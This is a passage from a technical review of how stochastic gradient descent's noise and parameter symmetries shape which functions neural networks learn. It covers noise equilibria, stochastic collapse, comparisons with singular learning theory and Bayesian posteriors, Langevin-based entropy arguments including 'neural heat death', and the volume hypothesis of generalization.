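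They model SGD as a continuous process with Gaussian noise. Let $\Sigma$ be the covariance matrix of the single-example gradients, and let the training loss include a penalty $\gamma\|\theta\|^2$ on large weights, known as weight decay. With one unit of time equal to $1/\eta$ steps, $C$ changes at the rate

$$\frac{dC}{dt}=-4\gamma C+\frac{\eta}{B}\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma A).$$

For $f(x)=uvx$ without a penalty, the trace equals $-C$ times the variance of $g$, which gives the exponential decay found above.

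The theorem is that the drift vanishes at exactly one point of each orbit, the *noise equilibrium*, unless it is zero along the whole orbit. This is because a symmetry that enlarges some weights shrinks their gradients by the same factor. In the example, the gradient for $v$ is $gu$ and the gradient for $u$ is $gv$. When $u$ is the larger weight, the noise is stronger in $v$. Noise increases the square of a weight on average, so the gap between $u^2$ and $v^2$ shrinks. The drift back toward the equilibrium gets stronger with distance along the orbit in either direction.

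The equilibrium can lie at infinity, as it does with batch normalization when there is no weight decay. Batch normalization makes the loss independent of the length of a unit's incoming weight vector $w$, so the gradient is always perpendicular to $w$. By Pythagoras, a step increases the squared length from $\|w\|^2$ to $\|w\|^2+\eta^2\|g\|^2$, where $g$ is now the gradient for $w$. The weights therefore grow without limit unless weight decay stops them.

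Several conditions limit the result:

- The symmetry must hold for the loss of every single example.
- The noise must persist. At a solution that fits every example exactly, all gradients are zero and every point of the orbit is stationary.
- The matrix $A$ must be symmetric. Rotations of a linear hidden layer don't qualify, so the equilibrium leaves the layer's orientation undetermined, just as the conservation laws did.
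- The proof that SGD converges to the equilibrium needs further assumptions about how the noise varies during training.

Ziyin and colleagues consider the exception for exact fits unimportant for large language models, which are trained on far more text than they could fit perfectly.

### Balanced noise is not always flat

For $f(x)=uvx$, the noise equilibrium is also the flattest point of the fiber, but in networks with more than one output the two points can differ. One example is a linear network with one input of variance 1, one hidden unit with incoming weight $b$, and two outputs with outgoing weights $a_1$ and $a_2$. The target is $(x,0)$, so a network that computes it has $a_1b=1$ and $a_2=0$. The labels contain independent noise with variance 1 in the first output and variance 99 in the second.

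At such a solution, one SGD step changes $a_1^2+a_2^2-b^2$ on average by

$$\eta^2\big[(1+99)\,b^2-a_1^2\big].$$

The noise in the second output disturbs only the outgoing weights, because $a_2=0$ keeps it from reaching $b$. The change is zero when $a_1^2=100\,b^2$, so the equilibrium has $a_1^2=10$ and $b^2=0.1$. The sum of the curvatures in all directions is $a_1^2+2b^2$, which is 10.2 at equilibrium, while the smallest value on the fiber is about 2.8. Starting from $a_1=b=1$, where the sum is 3, SGD makes the minimum more than three times as sharp without changing the function. If both outputs had equally noisy labels, the equilibrium would be the flattest point on the fiber.

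In experiments with two-layer linear networks, Ziyin and colleagues found that SGD ended at sharper or flatter minima depending on the data. Their conclusion that there is no causal relationship between SGD and sharpness goes too far, because the noise does change the sharpness, in a direction that depends on the data.

Their other experiments support the predicted equilibrium. In matrix factorization, SGD ended close to the predicted balance between the two layers, while full-batch gradient descent from the same starting point ended more than ten times as far away. In deep linear networks trained on MNIST, the norms of the intermediate layers converged to a common value even from different starting values. They also trained a two-layer tanh network to reproduce its 40-dimensional inputs, using labels with noise of variance 5 in one coordinate and 1 in the others. After 10,000 steps, SGD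 had produced a hidden representation that matched the prediction for linear networks, but gradient descent had not.

### Stochastic collapse

Besides moving the parameters within a fiber, the noise can also carry them to the fiber of a simpler function. The previous section described sets that training can't leave, such as the set where a tanh unit's weights are all zero or the set where two units are identical. *Stochastic Collapse* (Chen, Kunin and colleagues, 2023) studies when the noise of SGD draws nearby parameters into these sets.

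The network $f(x)=uvx$ shows how this works near the origin, where its only hidden unit is silent. For $x=1$ and a product $uv$ close to zero, a step with label $y$ has approximately the effect

$$u+v\ \mapsto\ (1+\eta y)(u+v),\qquad u-v\ \mapsto\ (1-\eta y)(u-v).$$

Let the labels be $2.1$ and $-1.9$ with equal probability, so that the best function has $w=0.1$, and let $\eta=0.1$. Each step multiplies $u+v$ by 1.21 or 0.81. One step of each kind multiplies it by 0.98, so in the long run it halves about every 69 steps. The difference $u-v$ shrinks faster. SGD therefore converges to the origin, where the network computes the zero function, even though the origin is a saddle of the average loss. With $\eta=0.01$, the factors for $u+v$ are 1.021 and 0.981. Their product is above 1, so the network escapes from the origin and learns.

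Averages over many runs can hide this effect. With $\eta=0.1$, the mean factor for $u+v$ is 1.01, so its average over runs grows near the origin even though it shrinks in almost every run.

Near the origin, the unit collapses if the mean label is smaller in size than about $\eta/2$ times the mean squared label. Chen and colleagues prove a similar condition for a single neuron with a smooth activation, in which a measure of the signal in the data competes with the learning rate times the variance of the label noise. For a set that training approaches along one direction $z$, with the set at $z=0$, their general condition is

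$$L''(0)+\tfrac12D''(0)>0,$$

where $D(z)$ is the variance of the gradient noise multiplied by $\eta/2B$. The set attracts training if this holds and doesn't if the sum is negative. A negative $L''(0)$ means that the loss falls as the parameters move away, so sufficiently strong noise can hold SGD at a saddle or even a local maximum. When there are several directions perpendicular to the set, they have a sufficient condition but not a necessary one.

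They trained VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, replacing ReLU with the smooth activation GELU. They counted a neuron as vanished if its incoming and outgoing weights were both below 10% of the largest norm in its layer, and two neurons as identical if their weights differed by at most 10% of their norms. After $10^5$ steps for VGG-16 and $10^6$ for ResNet-18, several layers contained large clusters of nearly identical neurons. Neurons with similar incoming weights also had similar outgoing weights, as expected under collapse. In VGG-16, the share of independent neurons dropped sharply where the layers widen from 256 to 512 channels.

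Higher learning rates generally left fewer independent neurons. Batch size had a more complicated effect, even though the condition above depends on learning rate and batch size only through their ratio $\eta/B$. The one-directional theory is therefore incomplete for these networks.

Collapse might also explain why it helps to keep the learning rate high after the loss has stopped improving. In a two-layer linear network with suitably aligned and balanced initial weights, Chen and colleagues show that SGD doesn't learn patterns in the data that are weaker than a threshold proportional to the learning rate. The longer training stays at a high rate, the closer the weights for these patterns get to zero, and the longer they take to grow after the rate drops. Weak patterns, which are more likely to be noise, then stay unlearned.

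In the image classifiers, the training loss and test accuracy had leveled off after $10^4$ steps at a learning rate of 0.1. Waiting longer before lowering the rate to 0.01 led to higher final accuracy, and the networks had fewer independent neurons when the rate was lowered. This result, averaged over eight runs, agrees with the explanation, but longer training at a high rate also changes other things, and the experiment didn't test whether the benefit disappears when collapse is prevented.

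### Merging neurons in blocks

Ramachandran and Sra (2026), in *Percolation Dynamics in Optimization*, follow the collapse over time. They link two subnetworks whose weights come close and stay close, and track the largest linked group. Neurons in a single layer can join such groups one at a time, but large groups can merge at once in a network with nested symmetries, where whole subnetworks are interchangeable.

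They detect these merges by comparing many training runs. Suppose $n$ groups of equal size merge into one, and at a given moment this has happened in a fraction $q$ of the runs. The variance of the largest group's size across runs, divided by its squared mean, is

$$\frac{q(1-q)(n-1)^2}{\big(1+q(n-1)\big)^2}.$$

It is zero before and after the merge and peaks at $(n-1)^2/(4n)$, when $q=1/(n+1)$. For two groups, the peak is $1/8$ and occurs when a third of the runs have merged. A series of merges at increasing scales produces a series of peaks, which Ramachandran and Sra call a variance cascade.

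They report such cascades in multilayer perceptrons on tabular and image data and in a transformer trained on modular arithmetic, though the statistical support varies between settings. In a comparison between a flat layer and a binary tree built from the same units, large block merges occurred only in the tree. The height formula follows from the arithmetic of merging, so it would hold whatever caused the merges, and the experiments measure when the peaks occur but not this height. The cascades are therefore stronger evidence about when merges happen than about the role of gradient noise.

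Their theory also implies that if the noise near a set is equally strong in $k$ perpendicular directions, it can trap training on its own only when $k=1$. With more directions, random sideways steps increase the distance from the set and cancel the inward effect. Two neurons with hundreds of weights each can differ in hundreds of directions, so for them to merge, either the noise must act in only a few of those directions or something else must pull the neurons together. Ramachandran and Sra find that weight decay also drives merges in training with AdamW, a widely used optimizer.

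### SGD and the Bayesian posterior

In singular learning theory, a Bayesian posterior favors parameters with small learning coefficients, but SGD need not. In a discussion of Ege Erdil's essay *My impression of singular learning theory*, one commenter could see why SGD would favor broad basins but not why it would be attracted to the points where several of them intersect. Liam Carroll, who has written introductions to the theory, replied "We don't know yet!" when a reader asked whether SGD finds points with a low learning coefficient.

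Erdil accepted that the most singular points dominate the long-run behavior of SGD, assuming its noise acts like random thermal motion, but he doubted that this matters. For $f(x)=uvx$ with target zero, all points of the cross $uv=0$ compute the same function, so a bias toward the origin, where the two lines cross, doesn't change any prediction. Another participant replied that it could matter if training stops slightly short of the minimum, or if the minimum-loss set contains several functions that differ away from the training data.

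Let $x=1$, let the labels be $1$ and $-1$ with equal probability, and start SGD at $(1,0)$ with $\eta=0.01$. By the formula for $u^2-v^2$, the imbalance decays while $uv$ stays near zero, so the parameters move along the $u$-axis toward the origin, where the two lines of the cross meet. Their distance from the origin falls from 1 to about 0.4 in 20,000 steps and keeps shrinking. If every label is 0 instead, all gradients vanish on the cross, so SGD stays at the first point it reaches there.

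The average loss differs only by a constant between the two cases, so the low-loss volume is the same in both, and it concentrates near the crossing only logarithmically as the tolerance shrinks. SGD either converges to the crossing exponentially fast or does not converge to it at all. SGD can therefore reach singular points through a mechanism that depends on the noise, not on the volume around them.

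In the model $f(x)=uvx$, the noise of SGD is always perpendicular to the fiber. *Developmental interpretability* gives an informal argument, which it calls hand-waving, that random batches make the parameters wander along the minimum-loss set until a singularity traps them. This describes the noise in $f(x)=uvx$ poorly. *Noise Balance and Stationary Distribution of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) also distinguishes SGD noise from noise that moves the parameters along the fiber. Adding independent noise to gradient descent makes the weights diffuse without limit along the rescaling direction, whereas SGD balances them.

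### Tests on small loss landscapes

Corlouer and Macé (2024), in *Degeneracies are sticky for SGD*, compared SGD with the posterior on models $f(x)=Q(\theta)x$, where $Q$ is a polynomial in one or two parameters. The inputs were Gaussian, the labels were pure noise, and the average loss was $Q^2$ up to a constant. In two of their landscapes, the minimum-loss set is the line $\theta_1=0$. The learning coefficients in the table follow from the volume formula in the earlier section.

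| Loss | On the line | At the origin | Where SGD went |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(\theta_1^2+\theta_2^2)^2\,\theta_1^2$ | $\lambda=\tfrac12$ | $\lambda=\tfrac13$ | slowly along the line toward the origin |
| $(\theta_1^2+\theta_2^2)^2\,\theta_1^4$ | $\lambda=\tfrac14,\ m=1$ | $\lambda=\tfrac14,\ m=2$ | to the line, where it stopped |

The gradient of a single example is a random number times $\nabla Q$. In the first landscape, $\nabla Q$ is nonzero on the line except at the origin. The noise pushes $\theta_1$ away from zero, and the loss then pulls $\theta_2$ toward the origin. The runs zigzagged along the line and slowed as they approached the origin. In the second landscape, $\nabla Q$ is zero on the whole line. Near the line, the noise multiplies $\theta_1$ by random factors, as in stochastic collapse, so the parameters approach the line and then stop moving.

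Corlouer and Macé treat the second landscape as a case where the posterior concentrates at the most degenerate point but SGD does not reach it. The contrast is real but weaker than this suggests. The origin and the line have the same $\lambda$ and differ only in multiplicity, so the posterior also shifts toward the origin only logarithmically.

Corlouer and Macé's one-dimensional landscapes have two separate minima. With the loss $(\theta+\theta_0)^2(\theta-\theta_0)^4$, $\theta_0=1.8$, a step size of 0.01 and batches of 20, almost all of 10,000 runs moved from the sharp minimum at $-\theta_0$ to the degenerate one within 500 steps. Ordinary instability can account for much of this movement, even though it looks like the Bayesian preference. The curvature at the sharp minimum is $2(2\theta_0)^4$, or about 336, and gradient descent with this step size is unstable above 200. The curvature reaches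 200 at $\theta_0\approx1.58$, close to the 1.6 above which they saw runs escape. When both minima were degenerate, with exponents 4 and 6, no run escaped from the less degenerate one.

For models that are linear in the input and analytic in the parameters, they also show that the covariance of the gradient noise near a minimum is proportional to the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. SGD therefore has almost no noise in the directions where the loss is flattest. They acknowledge that landscapes with one or two parameters differ greatly from those of real networks, whose critical points are mostly saddles.

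This shape of the noise is also the obstacle to a general theorem. Larsson (2026), in *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials*, obtains a partial result in favor of singular points, covered in the next section, for noise that is equally strong in every direction. The method doesn't directly extend to noise shaped like the second derivatives.

### A tempered posterior

Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2026), in *Almost Bayesian*, propose a closer link between SGD and the posterior. They treat late training as diffusion through a porous material, in which the low-loss parameters are the pores. In ordinary diffusion, the distance from the starting point grows like $t^{1/2}$. In small fully connected networks, they found that it grows faster than this early in training and more slowly later. They attribute the slowdown to the geometry of the pores and describe it by

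$$\text{distance}\sim t^{\,d_s/2\lambda},$$

where $\lambda$ is the local learning coefficient. The *spectral dimension* $d_s$ measures how quickly the process reaches new parts of parameter space: the volume visited by time $t$ grows like $t^{d_s/2}$.

From this relation they derive an effective diffusion coefficient $D$ and a long-run density for the parameters,

$$D=\xi^{\,2-2\lambda/d_s},\qquad p(\theta)\propto e^{-L(\theta)/D},$$

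where $\xi$ is the length scale over which they average the motion. With a flat prior, the posterior after $n$ examples is proportional to $e^{-nL}$, so the density has the form of a posterior based on $1/D$ examples. A posterior with its likelihood raised to a power in this way is called *tempered*. The correction for accessibility enters through $D$. If $\xi=10$ and $d_s=100$, the effective number of examples is 10 where $\lambda=150$ and 100 where $\lambda=200$.

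The derivation assumes large batches, a scalar diffusion coefficient late in training, and parameters close to a critical point. Hennick and De Baerdemacker also assume that a steady state exists, and they claim the result only for plain SGD. Most importantly for the objection, the formula holds only within a region where $D$, and therefore $\lambda$, is approximately constant. It describes the distribution of SGD's parameters inside such a region but doesn't compare regions with different learning coefficients, and that comparison is needed to show that SGD favors singular points.

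The formula can fail even within one region. On the hyperbola $uv=1$, both the loss and $\lambda$ are constant, so the formula gives all points of a bounded piece the same density. With persistent label noise, SGD instead concentrates around $(1,1)$ or $(-1,-1)$. The formula leaves out this drift along the fiber because it treats the noise as independent of direction.

The exact singularities may also matter less in practice than in theory. *Initial Quick Thoughts on Singular Learning Theory* (2025) points out that differences in loss smaller than the gradient noise don't noticeably affect the optimizer, so many regions behave as if they were singular although their loss isn't exactly constant. The learning rate and batch size, as well as the realization map, determine which regions behave this way.

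## Long-run distribution over functions under isotropic noise

Suppose the noise in training were equally strong in every direction of parameter space. We could then calculate how much time training spends near each function in the long run. The standard model of this kind is Langevin dynamics, which also underlies the sampler for learning coefficients. It adds Brownian motion $B_t$, a continuous random walk, to gradient flow:

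$$d\theta_t=-\nabla U(\theta_t)\,dt+\sqrt{2T}\,dB_t.$$

Here $U$ is the loss plus any penalty, and the *temperature* $T$ sets the strength of the noise. If $U$ rises steeply enough far from the origin, the distribution of the parameters converges to the *Gibbs distribution*, $p(\theta)\propto e^{-U(\theta)/T}$, from any starting point.

Without a penalty, integrating this distribution over a fiber, where the loss has the constant value $\ell(f)$, gives

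$$p(f)\propto e^{-\ell(f)/T}\,Z(f),$$

where the *fiber weight* $Z(f)$ measures the volume of parameters per unit of function space near $f$. If two functions have equal loss and one has three times the fiber weight, the network spends three times as long near it.

### Fibers that run to infinity

For $f(x)=uvx$, this weight is infinite because the coordinate $a=\tfrac12\log|u/v|$ along each branch of $uv=w$ is unbounded. The noise moves the parameters farther and farther along the branch, so their distribution has no equilibrium.

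Portilheiro and colleagues add a penalty $\tfrac{\gamma}{2}\|\theta\|^2$ and then let $\gamma$ go to zero. On the fiber of $w$, the penalty equals $\gamma|w|\cosh 2a$. With $\alpha=\gamma/T$, the weight of one branch becomes

$$Z_\alpha(w)=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}e^{-\alpha|w|\cosh 2a}\,da.$$

The integrand stays close to 1 until $|a|$ reaches about $\tfrac12\log(1/\alpha)$ and then drops sharply. The weight of every nonzero $w$ therefore grows like $\log(1/\alpha)$. Dividing by this common factor leaves a finite limit $\Omega(w)$, whose logarithm is called the *renormalized entropy*. Here $\Omega(w)=1$ for every nonzero $w$, so the fibers do not favor one nonzero product over another.

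Convergence to the limit is slow. The weight at $w=0.1$ is 1.49 times the weight at $w=1$ for $\alpha=0.01$, 1.17 times for $\alpha=10^{-6}$ and 1.08 times for $\alpha=10^{-12}$. The earlier preference for the zero function also came mostly from the cutoff on $|u|$ and $|v|$. Raising this cutoff from 1 to 1,000 lowers the ratio of the area around $w=0$ to the area around $w=\tfrac12$ from 8 to 1.3.

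Diagonal networks of any width and depth behave the same way, and Portilheiro and colleagues prove that for these networks the result also describes training without a penalty. By time $t$, free diffusion gives each parameter a variance of about $2Tt$. A penalty of strength $\gamma$ alone would allow a variance of $T/\gamma$, so the network behaves as if it had a penalty of strength $1/(2t)$, which weakens over time. Their bound on the remaining error shrinks like $1/\sqrt{\log t}$, so halving the bound from its value at $t=100$ requires training until $t=10^8$. In 512 simulated runs with two inputs, target weights $(1,-1)$ and $T=0.2$, the distribution changed little between $t=1{,}000$ and $t=10{,}000$ and was close to the predicted one.

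Isotropic noise can still favor singular points within a fiber, which is the subject of Larsson's partial result. For example, the minima of the loss $\tfrac12u^2v^2$ form the cross $uv=0$. Far out on the $u$-axis, the noise makes $v$ fluctuate with variance $T/u^2$. The force on $u$ is $-uv^2$, which averages to $-T/u$ and so pulls the parameters toward the crossing at the origin.

### Two orders of limits

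The result is different if the temperature goes to zero before the penalty does. At low temperature, only the points of a fiber with the smallest penalty matter. On $uv=w$, the smallest value of $\tfrac12(u^2+v^2)$ is $|w|$, at the balanced points where $|u|=|v|$. Training then selects the function with the smallest $|w|$ among those with minimum loss. For products of matrices, the *nuclear norm*, the sum of the singular values, replaces $|w|$.

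| Network | Temperature to zero first | Penalty to zero first |
|---|---|---|
| Diagonal, two layers | smallest $\sum_i\lvert w_i\rvert$ | no preference |
| Diagonal, $D$ layers | smallest $\sum_i\lvert w_i\rvert^{2/D}$ | no preference |
| $f(x)=UV^\top x$, square matrices | smallest nuclear norm | small singular values |
| ReLU, two or more hidden layers, no biases | smallest total squared weight | the zero function |

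The earlier diagonal network, with the single training example $(1,2)$ labeled 2, shows that the order of the two limits matters. Taking the temperature to zero first selects the weights $(0,1)$, which gradient flow also reached from a very small start. If the penalty goes to zero first, no weights are selected, because the loss is zero along the whole line $w_1+2w_2=2$ and the distribution spreads along it without limit. The convergence theorem excludes such cases by requiring that the loss grow in every direction of $w$. The entropy result for diagonal networks therefore doesn't determine which perfect fit training would reach when the data allow an unbounded set of them.

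### Small singular values in linear networks

For the linear network $f(x)=UV^\top x$ with $n\times n$ matrices, the renormalized entropy does depend on the function. When $n=2$, the weight of an invertible matrix $W=UV^\top$ is the average, over all unit vectors $q$, of

$$\frac{1}{\|Wq\|}.$$

Matrices that shrink some direction have a larger weight. A $2\times 2$ matrix with singular values $(1,0.1)$ has 2.4 times the weight of one with singular values $(1,1)$, and a matrix with singular values $(1,0.01)$ has 3.8 times that weight. Dividing a $2\times 2$ matrix by 10 multiplies its weight by 10. For larger $n$, Portilheiro and colleagues take the factor by which $W$ changes volumes in each subspace of dimension $\lfloor n/2\rfloor$, raise it to the power $-\lceil n/2\rceil$, and average over the subspaces.

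The bias comes from parameters far out on the fiber. A change of basis in the hidden layer can enlarge some directions in $U$ and shrink them in $V$. Most of the volume lies where the change enlarges about half the directions in $U$ and shrinks the rest. For $n=2$, this volume grows like $1/\alpha$, much faster than the $\log(1/\alpha)$ growth from a single rescaling.

The formula for $n=2$ agrees with the learning coefficients in the earlier table. Near the zero matrix, the weight grows like $1/\|W\|$, so the volume with loss below $\varepsilon$ shrinks like $\varepsilon^{3/2}$ instead of $\varepsilon^2$. Near a matrix of rank 1, the weight grows only logarithmically, which gives the multiplicity of 2.

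Portilheiro and colleagues tested the prediction in 2,048 runs without a penalty, using a $4\times4$ network with the identity matrix as target and $T=0.2$. By $t=10{,}000$, the smaller singular values had shifted toward zero, as predicted. The distribution $e^{-\ell(W)/T}$, which ignores the fiber weight, didn't match the runs. They conjecture that their convergence theorem extends to linear networks but have proved it only for diagonal ones.

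### Heat death in ReLU networks

Portilheiro and colleagues prove that, under the conditions below, the probability that a ReLU network computes the zero function goes to 1 as the penalty vanishes, so the network loses what it has learned. They call this *neural heat death*.

The proof is short. Consider a network without biases that has $D$ layers of weights. Multiplying all its weights by $c>0$ multiplies its output by $c^D$. Substitute $\theta=\xi/\sqrt\alpha$, which turns the penalty into a standard Gaussian distribution for $\xi$. The probability of the zero function is then

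$$\Pr(f=0)=\frac{e^{-\ell(0)/T}\,\Pr(f_\xi=0)}{\mathbb E\big[e^{-\ell(\alpha^{-D/2}f_\xi)/T}\big]}.$$

As $\alpha$ goes to zero, the output of any nonzero $f_\xi$ grows without bound and its loss goes to infinity, so its contribution to the denominator goes to zero. When $f_\xi=0$, the contribution stays at $e^{-\ell(0)/T}$. The denominator therefore approaches the numerator.

The loss confines large weights to narrow valleys in a working network but doesn't constrain the weights of a dead one. A dead network's weights can therefore spread in all $N$ directions, and the volume available to them grows like $\alpha^{-N/2}$ as $\alpha$ shrinks. The dead network's higher loss reduces its probability only by a fixed factor, which this growth outweighs once $\alpha$ is small enough.

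The theorem assumes that random weights have a positive chance of giving the zero function. This holds for bias-free networks with at least two hidden layers, because a hidden layer after the first outputs only zeros when all its incoming weights are negative. Portilheiro and colleagues say that it also holds for networks with hidden biases. But biases after the first hidden layer break the scaling rule the proof uses, so the theorem doesn't directly cover deep networks that have them.

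The loss must also go to infinity when any nonzero function is scaled up. Squared error has this property if the inputs cover the whole input space. With a finite training set, the same argument shows only that the outputs on the training inputs go to zero. Cross-entropy doesn't have the property if the network can classify every training example correctly, because scaling up a function that does so lowers the loss. The probability of correct classifiers then doesn't go to zero, so heat death doesn't follow.

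Portilheiro and colleagues simulated a network with one input, three hidden layers of three units and 24 weights. The training inputs were $-1$ and $1$, with targets 0.5 and 1. They ran 512 trials at $T=0.2$ up to time 320 for each of five penalty strengths, from 0 to 0.1. Without a penalty, the fraction of networks computing the zero function rose toward 1, and the average loss rose with it. With a penalty, the final fractions agreed with the Gibbs prediction. At this temperature, the zero function's higher loss lowers its probability by a factor of only about 5 compared with a perfect fit.

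In networks this narrow, a layer can easily block an input by having all its units inactive. With symmetric random weights, this happens for a given input with probability $2^{-n}$ in a layer of $n$ units, which is $1/8$ for three units and about $10^{-30}$ for 100. The theorem still holds for wide networks, but the penalty may have to be extremely small before the zero function dominates.

### Functions that change slowly with the parameters

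Portilheiro and colleagues also explain the fiber weight through the neural tangent kernel. Let $J$ be the derivative of the function with respect to the parameters, and let $K=JJ^\top$ be the kernel. Where the rank of $J$ is constant,

$$Z_\alpha(f)=\int_{\text{fiber of }f}\frac{e^{-\alpha\|\theta\|^2/2}}{\sqrt{\det{}^{+}K(\theta)}}\,d\theta,$$

where $d\theta$ measures volume along the fiber and $\det^+$ is the product of the nonzero eigenvalues. A small determinant means that the function changes slowly as the parameters move. Random motion then takes longer to leave its neighborhood, so the function gets more weight.

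The size of the fiber also matters, and its effect can cancel that of the factor $1/\sqrt K$. For $f(x)=uvx$ at the input 1, $K=u^2+v^2$. A small interval $da$ of the rescaling parameter covers a length of $\sqrt{u^2+v^2}\,da$ on the hyperbola, and dividing by $\sqrt K$ leaves $da$. The same interval covers more length far from the balanced point, but the function changes faster there by the same factor.

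For a ReLU network with one hidden layer and $n_0\ge2$ inputs, let $r_i$ be unit $i$'s outgoing weight times the norm of its incoming weights. The renormalized entropy contains the term

$$-(n_0-1)\sum_i\log|r_i|,$$

which favors weak units. When a unit is weak, changing the direction of its incoming weights barely changes the function.

This preference depends on what counts as uniform. Without the loss, the limiting weight is constant in $r_i$ and in the direction of the incoming weights, so the distribution over functions is unbiased in these coordinates. The same distribution is biased relative to uniform volume in function space. For example, if a unit has ten inputs and its strength is limited to 1, a constant weight in $r_i$ gives a 1% probability of a strength below 0.01, whereas uniform volume would give a probability of $10^{-20}$. The kernel formula compares only functions in regions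 of the same rank, so it doesn't explain heat death by itself.

### Designing a bias

Aladrah, Ballarin and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and inverse design of implicit bias in stochastic learning*, avoid infinite fibers by keeping only one point of each orbit, where the weights are balanced. For $f(x)=uvx$ with positive weights, this is the line $u=v$. Their calculation gives $w=uv$ a density proportional to

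$$\frac{e^{-\ell(w)/T}}{w}.$$

They describe the factor $1/w$ as a penalty of $\tfrac T2\log w$ on the loss, but the density implies twice that, $T\log w$. The density also has infinite total mass near $w=0$, so it isn't a probability distribution unless small values of $w$ are excluded.

This strong bias toward zero contradicts the absence of bias that Portilheiro and colleagues found. It comes from how Aladrah and colleagues select the balanced line. They in effect measure the area of a thin strip in which $|u^2-v^2|$ is below a fixed tolerance. This strip narrows as $w$ grows, so large products get less weight. The same line also satisfies $\log(u/v)=0$, and a strip with a fixed tolerance in $\log(u/v)$ gives every $w$ equal weight. Aladrah and colleagues justify their choice by the Euclidean lengths of the orbit directions, but acknowledge that the condition has no role in the training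 dynamics.

They then use the penalty to design parametrizations that make some features $z_i$ of a model sparse. They write each of these features as a product $u_iv_i$, which should add a logarithmic penalty on $|z_i|$. In one test, they used SGD to reconstruct a signal with three nonzero frequencies among 64 candidates from 32 noisy samples. The factored model isolated the three frequencies, while an ordinary linear model fitted the samples with many spurious ones.

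Another test was to reconstruct a piecewise-constant signal of 200 points from 60 noisy measurements. Writing the jumps between neighboring points as products reduced the test error from 1.39 to 0.079. The sum of the absolute jumps in the reconstruction fell from about 130 to 23.

These experiments show that changing the parametrization can change which function SGD finds, but they don't show that noise is responsible. Gradient flow from small initial weights favors sparse solutions in the same factored model without any noise. Comparing different noise levels with the initial weights held fixed would help separate the two causes.

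### Entropy of balanced linear networks

Menon and Yu (2025), in *An entropy formula for the Deep Linear Network*, also restrict the parameters to balanced ones, but they keep a whole orbit for each function. Their networks multiply $N$ square matrices $W_N\cdots W_1=X$, with balance meaning that $W_{p+1}^\top W_{p+1}=W_pW_p^\top$ for neighboring layers. For an invertible $X$, the balanced points in its fiber differ only by rotations and reflections of the hidden layers. They form a set of finite volume, so no penalty is necessary. If the singular values $\sigma_i$ of $X$ are distinct, the logarithm of this volume is

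$$S(X)=\text{constant}+\frac12\sum_{i<j}\log\frac{\sigma_i^2-\sigma_j^2}{\sigma_i^{2/N}-\sigma_j^{2/N}}.$$

For two layers of $2\times2$ matrices, rotating the hidden layer moves the parameters around a circle of length $2\pi\sqrt{2(\sigma_1+\sigma_2)}$, and the formula reduces to $\tfrac12\log(\sigma_1+\sigma_2)$ plus a constant. *On the Entropy Formula for Real, Complex, and Quaternionic Deep Linear Networks* (2026) extends the result to complex and quaternionic weights.

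This entropy increases with the singular values, which seems to contradict the preference for small ones. But Menon and Yu measure volumes of matrices with a metric derived from the balanced parameters. Converted to ordinary volume, the weight for the $2\times2$ case is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{\sigma_1\sigma_2(\sigma_1+\sigma_2)}},$$

which favors small singular values. Doubling both multiplies the circle's length by 1.41 but this weight by only 0.35. Portilheiro and colleagues recover the same weight as the first correction to the nuclear-norm penalty at low temperature.

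Menon and Yu conjecture that a small amount of noise selects among solutions that fit equally well, by minimizing the *free energy* $\ell(X)-T\,S(X)$ as $T$ goes to zero. They have in mind problems such as matrix completion, where only some entries of a matrix are known. The conjecture needs some further restriction. If every entry of a $2\times2$ matrix except the upper right one is known, the matrices

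$$\begin{pmatrix}1&t\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

can all fit the data, and for two layers their entropy grows without limit as $t$ increases. The free energy then has no minimum.

### Why these distributions don't describe SGD

Menon and Yu note that their work doesn't yet include SGD. The main obstacle is that SGD gradients are perpendicular to the orbits, whereas isotropic noise also moves the parameters along them.

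In *On the implicit regularization of Langevin dynamics with projected noise*, Menon, Stromme and Vacher (2026) study the effect of weakening the noise along the orbits of symmetries that preserve distances, such as rotations. If the symmetry leaves the initial distribution unchanged, weakening the noise in this way has the same effect on the distribution as keeping the noise isotropic and adding a drift toward orbits of smaller volume.

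The simplest case is a loss that depends only on the distance $r$ from the origin in $d$ dimensions. The orbits are spheres, whose volume is proportional to $r^{d-1}$. With isotropic noise, the long-run density of $r$ is proportional to $r^{d-1}e^{-\ell(r)/T}$. In ten dimensions, the density at $r=2$ is therefore 512 times the density at $r=1$ if the loss is the same at both radii. If the noise acts only along the radius, sideways steps no longer push the parameters outward, and the density is proportional to $e^{-\ell(r)/T}$, without the factor for the orbit's volume.

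Rescaling doesn't preserve distances, so this theorem doesn't cover it. In experiments by Aladrah and colleagues, SGD balanced the weights in ReLU networks, attention and matrix completion, and its noise also balances $u$ and $v$ in $f(x)=uvx$. So their balanced line reasonably describes where SGD ends up on an orbit, but the isotropic noise in their derivation wouldn't move SGD to that line.

Real gradient noise also varies with the parameters and the data, even in directions perpendicular to the orbits. According to Portilheiro and colleagues, the long-run distribution of SGD generally has persistent currents, so parameters keep circulating instead of settling into a Gibbs distribution. If a ReLU network outputs zero because every unit in one layer has a strictly negative preactivation, all gradients are zero and SGD without weight decay stops. Langevin noise keeps moving the weights and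 can make the layer active again. The volume of this dead region determines how often Langevin dynamics visits it, but the long-run behavior of SGD depends on whether training ever enters it.

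## Whether volume alone explains generalization

The *volume hypothesis* is that most networks that fit the training data generalize well, so almost any way of finding one would do. This might explain why SGD generalizes, even though it doesn't visit parameters in proportion to their volume.

For an exact statement, let $\mu$ be a distribution over parameters, such as the one from which training draws its starting weights. Let $S$ contain all parameters that classify every training example correctly. The hypothesis combines two claims:

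- Measured by $\mu$, most of $S$ has a test accuracy close to that of trained networks.
- Trained networks generalize mainly for this reason, and the bias of SGD is secondary.

Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, define the hypothesis by the claim about $S$ alone. The direct test, called *guess and check*, is to draw weights from $\mu$ until they fit the data, then measure their test accuracy.

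The claim about causes also requires a comparison with training. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, by Adam Scherlis and Nora Belrose, compares two regions $A$ and $B$ of low training loss by splitting the odds between them:

$$\log\frac{P(A)}{P(B)}=\log\frac{\mu(A)}{\mu(B)}+\log\frac{P(A)/\mu(A)}{P(B)/\mu(B)}.$$

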